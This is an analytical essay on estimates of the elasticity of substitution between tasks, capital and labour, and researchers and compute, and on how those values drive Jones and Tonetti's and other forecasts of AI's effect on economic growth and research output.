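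Even a small amount of new automation can make the measured elasticity between capital and labour much higher than the elasticity between tasks. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, every task costs about the same, and a 1% fall in the price of machines leads firms to automate one more task in every thousand. The ratio of machine tasks to human tasks then rises from 1 to 0.501/0.499, or by 0.4%. If the elasticity between tasks is σ, an economist would measure an elasticity of σ + 0.4 between capital and labour, which is 0.7 when σ is 0.3. An estimate of 0.5 is therefore compatible with any task elasticity from zero to 0.5, and this is part of Jones and Tonetti's case for using 0.3.

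Young's finding that the productivity of capital had been falling in the United States supports this reading of the data. Using different accounts, Jones and Tonetti also find that measured capital productivity in the private business sector has fallen by 1.0% a year since 1950, while labour productivity has risen by 2.3%. It is hard to believe that machines got worse for seventy years, and a task model can explain the decline without assuming that they did. Automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks, so each task gets less capital, and in a standard CES function this looks like a fall in the productivity of capital.

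The gap between the two elasticities depends on how long firms have to adjust. A study of year-to-year changes may capture very little new automation, so its estimate could be close to the elasticity between tasks. A study of changes over decades will capture much more. Many capital–labour estimates fall in between, and it is rarely possible to tell how much to subtract for new automation.

The upper bound also applies only to the kind of production that the data cover. The elasticity could be higher in research than in manufacturing, because a research team can sometimes work around a missing experiment, while a car factory can't make up for missing brakes with extra engines. It could also be lower, because a project that rests on a bad hypothesis may gain nothing from excellent work on every other task. The capital in these studies is also mostly buildings, vehicles and machinery, which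 can't take over thinking work as AI can. So an estimate of 0.5 from factories does not rule out 0.2 or 0.9 for research tasks.

### Scientists and computing power

Machine learning is one of the few fields in which researchers can count both the people and the computing power behind individual results. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used 136 computer-vision experiments from papers published between 2012 and 2021, 96 on classifying images and 40 on locating objects within them. The relevant elasticity is between scientists and computing power.

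For each experiment, Besiroglu and colleagues measured progress by how far a new model improved on the models that papers at the time used for comparison. They also estimated the computing power used to train it. The scientists were harder to measure because they differ in expertise, so the team trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to turn authors' track records into a single score, chosen to best predict citations and the quality of the journal or conference.

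The baseline model is a Cobb–Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity of substitution at one. Across both tasks, a 1% increase in computing power was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and a 1% increase in the scientists' score with about 0.28% to 0.30%. Tenfold more compute with the same scientists would therefore speed up progress by only 40% to 50%. These figures imply that a laboratory should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on compute, depending on the model. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20% of spending.

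Besiroglu and colleagues then use a growth model to estimate that if all R&D came to depend on compute to the same degree, US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% since 1948. This result depends on the elasticity. In the model, compute grows faster than the number of scientists, so with an elasticity below one, compute's share of research spending would shrink over time, and the boost to growth would shrink with it.

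To check the assumption, they added another term to the equation:

½ · ρ · β · γ · (log S − log C)²

S is the scientists' score, C is compute, and β and γ are the effects of compute and scientists on progress (this β is unrelated to the one for diminishing returns). At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the term disappears. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and a project with a lot of compute and weak scientists, or the reverse, makes less progress than the Cobb–Douglas function predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data for each version of their model. The estimates cluster tightly around one, or slightly above one for the tasks with the most data.

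This is the best evidence for an elasticity near one in AI research, but it has limitations. The extra term comes from an approximation to the CES function around σ = 1, which becomes less accurate as σ moves away from one. The method is therefore better for checking for small departures from one than for measuring large ones.

The estimate also depends on the units of the scientists' score, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of score has no natural unit. Doubling every score would change the estimates of β and γ, and therefore the value of ρ. Economists can avoid the problem by normalising, that is, measuring each input relative to a common benchmark such as its average, but the equation above uses plain logarithms. In the capital–labour literature, Gechert and colleagues found that normalising lowers the estimated elasticity by about 0.3 on average.

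The compute data are also incomplete, because they cover only the final training run of each model and leave out the trial runs that researchers used to choose its settings. This omission would matter little if projects with large final runs also did proportionally more experiments, but Besiroglu and colleagues do not know whether they did. Even if the elasticity between scientists and final training compute is near one, the elasticity between scientists and experiments could be much lower.

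### Laboratories, equipment and R&D staff

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimated the elasticity between R&D capital and R&D labour for United States research as a whole from 1968 to 2019. It measured research output by patent applications, and labour by the hours of scientists, engineers, technicians, health professionals and people in computing and mathematical jobs. For capital, it added up past R&D investment from the national accounts, assuming this investment loses 15% of its value each year.

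They estimated the CES function together with an equation for the two inputs' relative shares of income, so that both quantities and prices help determine the elasticity. Their preferred versions, which let the productivity of R&D capital rise and fall in long waves, give elasticities of 0.79 and 0.76, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.06. Simpler assumptions about productivity gave results from 0.74 to 2.53 and fitted the data much worse. As in studies of factories, productivity makes the elasticity hard to estimate. With only about fifty annual observations, the result depends heavily on how one models productivity.

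Other measures of research output give somewhat lower values. The better-fitting versions give about 0.6 when productivity growth replaces patents as the measure. Results using highly cited patents fall between 0.5 and 0.8.

These estimates are all below one, but the differences between them greatly affect how much AI could raise research output. Suppose AI could replace researchers perfectly and supply unlimited R&D labour, while R&D capital stayed fixed. Growiec and colleagues set capital's share at one third because no reliable data exist. With that share, unlimited labour could raise research output about 5-fold at an elasticity of 0.6, 13-fold at 0.7 and 81-fold at 0.8. A smaller capital share would raise these limits. With a share of 20%, the limit at an elasticity of 0.7 would be 43-fold.

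MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that progress at ten times the pace requires about 21.5 times as much research output. If R&D capital has a one-third share and stays fixed, reaching that through labour alone requires an elasticity of at least about 0.74. The estimates from patent applications are just above that threshold and those from productivity growth are below it, so whether labour alone could be enough depends on the measure of research output.

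The measure of capital is also a problem. In the US national accounts, R&D investment covers the whole cost of doing research, including researchers' pay. The capital stock calculated from it therefore consists largely of past research effort, with laboratories and equipment as only one part. The elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 may partly measure how well today's researchers can make up for a lack of earlier research, which is different from how far more thinking could make up for a shortage of microscopes or computers.

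Growiec and colleagues themselves take their results to mean that the real obstacle is researchers' need for ever more sophisticated equipment, because the supply of R&D capital has not kept up. Bloom and colleagues had argued instead that ideas are getting harder to find. Patent applications per unit of R&D labour did rise, by about 1.1% a year. But when Growiec and colleagues measure output by productivity growth, the productivity of R&D labour falls throughout the period, which fits Bloom and colleagues' account.

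### The values in forecasting models

People who build forecasting models have mostly taken their value for the elasticity between tasks from the capital–labour literature. Tadepalli lists three examples. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which projects how quickly AI could go from doing a small part of human work to doing nearly all of it, uses 0.67. Korinek and Suh's 2024 model of the transition to artificial general intelligence uses 0.5. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI that links investment in AI to automation and economic growth, uses 0.61, with a range from 0.17 to 0.83.

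These models borrow capital–labour estimates because AI has only begun to do the tasks they cover, so there is little history to estimate from. Capital replacing labour is the closest parallel in the existing data. *GATE* also models tasks across the whole economy, where capital–labour estimates are at least more relevant than they are in research. *GATE* acknowledges that real tasks could complement and replace each other in more complicated ways than its model allows.

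Central banks borrow estimates in much the same way. According to Gechert and colleagues, a Federal Reserve model uses 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, close to the mean estimate after correction for publication bias, while a Bank of Finland model uses 0.85, close to the uncorrected mean. Those models need an elasticity between capital and labour, but the AI models use the same number as an elasticity between tasks. If Jones and Tonetti are right that the capital-labour elasticity is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, then 0.5 to 0.67 is probably too high for ordinary production.

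Tadepalli applies the value of 0.61 from *GATE* to AI research, which takes it further from the original evidence. To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli's simulations draw the elasticity from between zero and 0.83. The lower bound reflects the low end of Whitfill and Wu's estimates from AI companies, and the upper bound is the top of the range in *GATE*.

The table below puts the borrowed values into Tadepalli's formula for research output, assuming that AI can do 90% of research tasks and supplies 1,000 times as much effort as the human researchers, whose number stays fixed. The last column gives the ceiling if AI effort became unlimited.

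| σ | Where the value appears | Effective researchers per human researcher | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | *GATE*, lower limit | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | Korinek and Suh | 93 | 100 |
| 0.61 | *GATE* and Tadepalli | 210 | 370 |
| 0.67 | Davidson | 300 | 1,100 |
| 0.83 | *GATE*, upper limit | 530 | 760,000 |

With a thousandfold AI effort, the three central values give results within a factor of about three of each other. The two ends of the range in *GATE* give results that differ by a factor of more than 30, and ceilings that differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. The closeness of the central values is not reassuring, because they all rely on the same capital–labour research. If that research is a poor guide to how AI and people divide up scientific work, all three models are wrong for the same reason.

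## Jones and Tonetti's growth projection with an elasticity of 0.3

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, lower than the central value in any of those three models, because they treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper bound. They use this value to make a detailed economic case that weak links will slow AI's effect on growth. They estimate how much automation has contributed to US productivity since 1950, then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. They measured how fast machines have been taking over tasks by asking ChatGPT, and their results depend as heavily on that rate as on the elasticity.

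### The historical argument

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Charles Jones's argument that none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Many of these technologies automated parts of research by giving scientists better tools. If automating some research tasks were enough to speed up growth permanently, growth should have sped up by now.

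Weak links would explain why it hasn't. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993, partly in response to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which was caused by a leak in a rubber seal called an O-ring. Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to jobs. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and when machines get better at it, the other tasks become more valuable.

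The steady 2% isn't enough to infer σ, though, because ideas were getting harder to find over the same period, and that alone could have cancelled out the gains from better research tools. Separating the two effects requires a model of what automation does.

### Where the gain from automation comes from

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms have to complete a fixed list of tasks. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

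output of task i = ψ_k,i · K_i + ψ_ℓ,i · L_i

K_i and L_i are the machines and labour that a firm assigns to task i, and the two ψ terms are their productivities at that task. Because the task's output is the sum of what the machines and labour produce, the firm uses whichever is cheaper per unit of output.

The benefit of automating a task comes after the switch, because the machine improves faster than the person it replaces. The switch itself brings no gain, because the firm makes it when the two costs are equal. Suppose a task costs $10 by hand and the cost of doing it by machine falls by 3.6% a year. On the day the machine's cost reaches $10, the firm saves nothing by switching. Twenty years later, the machine does the task for $4.80, while a person would still cost $10.

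For the whole economy this gives

productivity growth = g₀ + s_K · (g_k − g_ℓ)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that does not come from using more machines or more hours of work. The baseline g₀ is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, such as better products. The last term is how much faster machines improve than people each year, multiplied by s_K, the machines' share of income. When σ is below one, that share falls as machines improve, so machines would contribute less and less to growth if they never spread to new tasks.

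### Freezing automation in 1950

US business productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and machines received 35% of income on average. To split that growth between the baseline and machines' lead, Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate x, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. According to ChatGPT's answers, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which gives an x of about 1.7% a year.

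Automation concentrates workers on the remaining tasks, which in the model raises measured labour productivity by x/(1 − σ), or 2.4% a year at σ = 0.3. The actual rise was 2.3% a year, so new automation accounts for all of it, and baseline growth without new automation is about −0.1% a year. Machines must therefore have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

A baseline near zero is more plausible than it sounds because the official data already exclude the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti give the example of inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, which a college graduate today would probably not do much better than one from 1950.

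The 3.6 points are a lower bound if the tasks that machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Tasks hard for people need a lot of labour, so machines should take them over first.

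Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 at their actual rate but never took over another task. The machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, rather than the actual 42%, and at least 87% of productivity growth would have been lost. If automation had stopped in 1987, the loss would have been at least 57% of later growth in car making, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computer manufacturing.

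The frozen economy is only an accounting device. With no new tasks to automate, inventors would presumably have worked on other things, perhaps on making people better at the tasks they kept, and Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would have shifted. The 87% is also sensitive to σ and to the automation rate:

| Assumption | Baseline growth (at most) | Lead of machines (at least) | Growth lost by freezing (at least) |
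| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen for seventy years without new automation. People would have had to become steadily worse at their tasks, or the economy steadily worse at using its resources. That is hard to believe, so if ChatGPT's automation rate is right, 0.5 is too high for σ. The baseline turns negative once σ exceeds about 0.26, and a negative baseline is implausible enough to be a better argument for a low elasticity than anything in the capital–labour estimates.

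But the automation rate, x, could be wrong instead. Only the ratio x/(1 − σ) enters the calculation, so lowering x has the same effect as lowering σ. Jones and Tonetti noted in their January 2026 draft, which used σ = 0.5, that halving the automation rate gave exactly the same results as setting σ to zero. In the March version, halving it leaves machines with almost no lead over people, and the calculation could then guarantee a loss of only a few percent of growth. The historical accounting therefore can't confirm σ = 0.3 without an independent measure of automation.

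### Unlimited productivity in part of the economy

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at one set of tasks overnight and nothing else changed. The result is the fixed-effort ceiling from the first section, (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is now those tasks' share of GDP.

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5, unlimited productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2%. For a larger example, Jones and Tonetti take all cognitive work, meaning work that someone could do remotely on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so its share of GDP, s, is one third. At σ = 0.3, unlimited productivity in cognitive work would multiply GDP by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of 19%, which they give as 18%.

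| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 240% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

These gains are small for such an extreme assumption, but a 19% gain spread over ten years would still nearly double the usual growth rate. The calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, labour on those tasks would double, and the total gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. Not everyone could switch, so the gain is probably between 19% and 48%.

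### How research enters the model

The simulations add a stock of ideas, Q. Each 1% increase in Q makes machines about 4% more productive at every task they can do, but people only 0.5% more productive. Q grows according to the research production function from the first section, with λ = 1 and β = 3, values based on the work of Bloom and colleagues.

Research effort in this function is a fixed fraction of GDP. Growth economists call this a "lab equipment" model, because researchers use the same final goods as everyone else. It creates a feedback loop in which better machines take over more tasks, which raises GDP and therefore the research budget, and research produces more ideas for better machines.

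It also means that Jones and Tonetti never estimate an elasticity for research. A dollar of research buys the same mix of tasks as a dollar of any other output, so research has the same σ and automated share as the whole economy. In their model, AI cannot automate a machine learning laboratory sooner than a restaurant. This restriction matters a great deal even if 0.3 is the right elasticity for both research and the economy. If people can move to the remaining tasks, research output at σ = 0.3 can reach at most about 11 times what people could produce alone when machines can do 81% of the tasks, compared with the 720 times calculated earlier for 99%.

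Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it has a single stock of ideas in which a better training algorithm and a better tractor have the same effect. This is a fair objection to using the simulations as forecasts of AI research. They describe a feedback loop through the whole economy, including its factories and buildings, which would be slow even if a software intelligence explosion were possible.

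### The two simulations

The simulations start in 2020. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines across the economy improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in GDP per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth.

In the second case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a result of the equations, and in practice it means that growth becomes too fast for the model to be a useful description. This case is deliberately extreme and does not start from the actual economy, since growth is already 4.2% a year at the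 start, about twice the American average.

What happens in the long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

- **Machines eventually take over everything.** Growth then explodes. In the first simulation this takes a long time: Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk on the January draft, puts infinite income about two centuries away.
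- **People always do 3% of tasks.** Growth speeds up for decades, then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.
- **The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.** This is the baseline, and the outcome depends on how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If people kept 5% of tasks forever and machines became infinitely productive at the rest, then by the same fixed-effort formula, output would rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5.

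In the first simulation, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years. People who accept the historical pace of automation could therefore agree on the forecast for this century, even if they disagree about whether machines will ever do everything.

For the baseline, Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number:

Φ ≈ (g_ℓ + x/(1 − σ)) / g_Y

Here g_ℓ is the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, and g_Y is the initial growth rate of total GDP, about 3%. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, even with a constant population, and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one. Jones and Tonetti's full calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for the first simulation, which means growth would eventually reach 19% a year, and 2.06 for the second.

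With the historical automation rate, this approximation crosses one at a σ of about 0.32. The baseline value of 0.3 is very close to this threshold between steady growth and an eventual explosion, and the evidence for σ is too imprecise to determine which side is right. The January draft used a baseline σ of 0.5, which was on the explosive side.

The choice of elasticity matters less over the next few decades. After forty years, incomes are 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above it in the March draft. The gap is this small because both drafts start from the same past growth and the same pace of automation, and a feedback loop that starts slowly takes decades to build up. The elasticity matters far more for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, as in the cognitive example, where the January value gives a gain of 50% and the March value gives 19%.

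Charles Jones warns that AI's harms could come quickly even if its benefits come slowly. If a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can be very harmful, so someone could use an AI with superhuman software skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the same AI had much effect on growth.

### An even lower elasticity in later work

The value of σ has probably fallen again since March. In July 2026 the blog Bayesian Investor cited 0.2 from a newer version of the paper. The published version of Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* is consistent with that value. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates there that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, this time counted as half of all inputs. The formula above gives 19% for a half share at σ = 0.2 and 35% at σ = 0.3.

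The newer projections are nevertheless slightly faster. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones shows growth rising to 3.0% if past patterns continue, compared with 2.9% in the March paper. The "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario reaches 13%, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040, compared with just under 10% in the March paper's computer scenario. A lower σ alone should slow growth, so other parts of the calibration have probably changed too.

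### Asking ChatGPT how much work machines do

The automation rate is the weakest part of the evidence, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in a disclaimer in the January draft. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 100 essential tasks for each industry, then to estimate what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. They had considered hiring research assistants to go through the literature, but thought that keeping the assistants' methods consistent would be a major undertaking. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to get a margin of error.

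Asking ChatGPT repeatedly would show how much its answers vary, but it would not remove an error that all the answers share. The instructions limit the list to tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. The list therefore leaves out newer tasks, such as repairing computers, and because people do many of these, it may exaggerate how far automation has gone. The result also depends on how finely ChatGPT divides the work, since every task on the list counts equally. The printed instructions for car making tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

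Jones and Tonetti answer the more general complaint that a fixed list of tasks ignores new kinds of work by treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. When tasks are complements, adding a new one could even lower output, because it adds another possible weak link. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated but made many of the same predictions.

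That reply works well for farming but is harder to apply to research, where a new method can make an old task unnecessary. One could count the new method as a cheaper way to do the old task, but the model would then need to predict when researchers will find such methods, and past automation rates may be a poor guide.

### Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

Coey also objects that in the model, new ideas improve machines by the same percentage on every task, while companies have strong reasons to work on their bottlenecks. Charles Jones himself notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But the historical automation rate already reflects those incentives, since companies in 1970 also wanted to remove their bottlenecks. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be.

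Coey thinks AI could change λ and β themselves by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, with a stock that grows through investment in AI. These workers could take over from slow-improving people much faster than ordinary machines have. Coey concedes that building a better model along these lines is much harder than proposing one.

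In a July critique on Bayesian Investor, the blogger goes further and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger argues that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, too recently to show up clearly in industry data that end between 2017 and 2023. The blogger expects robots that can do general physical work around 2030, after which AI would outperform people at every task that growth requires. The blogger also expects Jones and Tonetti's model to produce similarly fast growth under these assumptions, so the dispute is mostly about the automation rate. The blogger mainly cites AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive benchmarks, which is weak evidence of how soon robots will be able to do physical work such as rewiring a house.

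The same post argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer among the remaining weak links. This is nearly true in the model. When machines do everything, output depends only on the stock of machines and their productivity. Because ideas improve machines equally on all tasks, σ has no direct effect on how fast that productivity grows. But the blogger also expects energy and similar limits to hold back growth after 2030. If computing improves quickly and energy supply improves slowly, the elasticity between those two inputs will still matter.

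## Whitfill and Wu's estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity between cognitive labour and research compute from the spending of leading AI companies. From the same data, they estimated 2.58 when they assumed that what matters is the total amount of research compute, and about zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

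### From cost minimisation to a regression

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company decides how much research it wants in a given year and then buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that will deliver it. Let H be the number of staff, K the amount of research compute, w the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. The company minimises wH + rK while keeping research output at its target:

[γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · H^ρ]^(1/ρ) = target

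Here γ is the weight on compute. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds exactly as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise the company could save money by shifting some of its budget. The ratio of the two inputs' marginal products therefore equals the ratio of their prices:

[γ/(1 − γ)] · (K/H)^(−1/σ) = r/w

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

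ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line, as in the studies of factories. Unlike the factory equation, Whitfill and Wu's main equation has no term for changing productivity.

The companies also had to decide how much compute to use for training their main models and serving customers. Whitfill and Wu set these decisions aside because, whatever a company decides, it still wants to do its research at the lowest cost. They assume that AI did none of the cognitive labour before 2025, so human staff account for all of H.

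### Where the data come from

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. That makes 25 company-years, but the regressions use 27 observations. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff. This doesn't bias the estimates if the research share of staff stayed constant. But if companies hired relatively more product staff after ChatGPT's release, research compute per *researcher* grew faster than measured, and the raw-compute estimate of σ is too low.

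The best wage data come from financial statements, which give total spending on staff at DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. These provide 13 observations, half of the total. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu searched job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports for the pay of a mid-level research scientist, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay.

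Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute by dividing the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using by the number of calculations those chips can do in an hour. For example, they used the price of Nvidia's A100 chips for OpenAI in 2022 and of the newer H100s in 2024. The exact mix of chips is partly guesswork.

Research compute is the least reliable variable. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for each company's notable models by year. If a company released no major model in a year, they carried over the previous year's figure. They then set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year, because *The Information* had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

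### The two estimates

With these data, the equation above gives a σ of 2.58. Each company gets its own constant, so the estimate depends on how each company changed over time rather than on differences between companies. The conventional standard error is 0.34. Whitfill and Wu also calculated a larger one, 0.66, by repeatedly adding random errors to each variable to reflect their uncertainty about the data. Even with the larger standard error, the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.9, entirely above one.

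Their second version starts from the idea that experiments may need to keep up with the largest models. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a company that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the size of its main training run:

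E = x · K / K_train

K_train is training compute, and x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If research compute equals training compute, the company can run one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand. As long as x stays fixed, its value has no effect on the estimate of σ. Each experiment now costs r · K_train / x, and the same cost minimisation gives

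ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(K_train) + constant

This regression gives a σ of −0.10, with a conventional standard error of 0.18 and a larger one of 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu interpret the result as approximately zero. With the larger standard error, the data are compatible with values of σ up to about 0.7. If staff receive 40% of the research budget, unlimited thinking would add nothing to research output at σ = 0 but could raise it 3.3-fold at σ = 0.7.

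The next table shows how the estimates change with the sample and the method. Each bracket gives the conventional standard error first and then, if Whitfill and Wu report one, a standard error that allows for errors in the data.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
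| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The gap between the two versions persists in every row, but the results are least convincing for the years since 2020, which are most like the present. For those years, the raw-compute estimate is no longer clearly above one, and the other estimate moves further outside the possible range.

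The last row deals with the possibility that something else raised both wages and compute use. For example, if researchers became better at using compute, companies might have paid them more and also given them more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of each company's relative prices that they could predict from local skilled wages, which a single AI company is unlikely to affect. This helps if the hidden cause is specific to the AI industry, but less so if local wages rose steadily along with everything else in the data.

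### Why the same budgets give opposite answers

A simple example shows how the two versions differ. Suppose wages stay constant and compute gets 30% cheaper every year. Each year, a company employs 2.5 times as many people, and its research compute and training compute each grow 4.5-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar recent growth rates for staff and training compute. Spending on staff then rises 2.5-fold a year and spending on research compute about 3.2-fold, so compute takes a growing share of the research budget.

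In the raw-compute version, compute became cheaper and the company spent a larger share of its budget on it, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes. The numbers in the example give a σ of about 1.6.

Counting near-frontier experiments instead gives a σ of about 0.8 from the same numbers. Research compute and training compute grew at the same rate, so the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Each one needs 4.5 times as much compute, at a price 30% lower, so it costs about 3.2 times as much. Experiments became more expensive but still took a larger share of the budget, as expected when inputs are complements.

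The company's behavior is the same in both calculations, so the answer depends on whether a useful experiment takes a fixed amount of compute or a fixed fraction of the largest training run. Spending data can't show which is correct. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and list this question among the gaps in the evidence.

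The example also suggests that −0.10 is too low even if experiments have to grow with the models. In the second regression, the coefficient on relative prices should be σ and the coefficient on training compute should be 1 − σ. Whitfill and Wu take their estimate from the first coefficient and do not report the second. Rough growth rates can't replace their data, but an estimate that used both coefficients could be well above zero.

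### Research compute set at a third of training compute

The second regression has a more basic problem. Because research compute is always one third of training compute, the outcome on the left-hand side is

ln(K/H) = ln(K_train) − ln(3) − ln(H)

Training compute is both part of the outcome and a control variable, so the regression fits that part perfectly and only staff numbers are left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, staff numbers rose by 0.10% for each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices. It provides no separate information about experiments. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the outcome, but much of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides.

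Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this estimate could be "badly wrong", because using a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Their larger standard errors don't account for this, because they reflect only independent random errors in each variable, not a mistake that links two of them.

The fixed ratio also weakens their main argument for the second version. They point out that if the raw-compute equation were right, adding training compute as a control should not change the coefficient on relative prices, yet the coefficient falls from 2.58 to about zero. But any error in the training-compute data appears in both the outcome and the control, so the control would absorb part of the outcome even if the raw-compute equation were right.

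The one-third ratio is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, but the research figure spreads the cost over several years. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute that year, which would double the ratio. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

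Only about a tenth of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If everything else counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on final runs, Z.ai seven times and MiniMax three and a half times. The training data in the 2025 study cover released models, so one third is far too low by this measure. But these ratios compare spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in the number of calculations is smaller.

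In an online discussion of an early version of the study, a critic raised the same problem. The method implied that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that an error in the level does not matter because, if true research compute is always 30 times the estimate, the factor of 30 changes the constant but not the slope.

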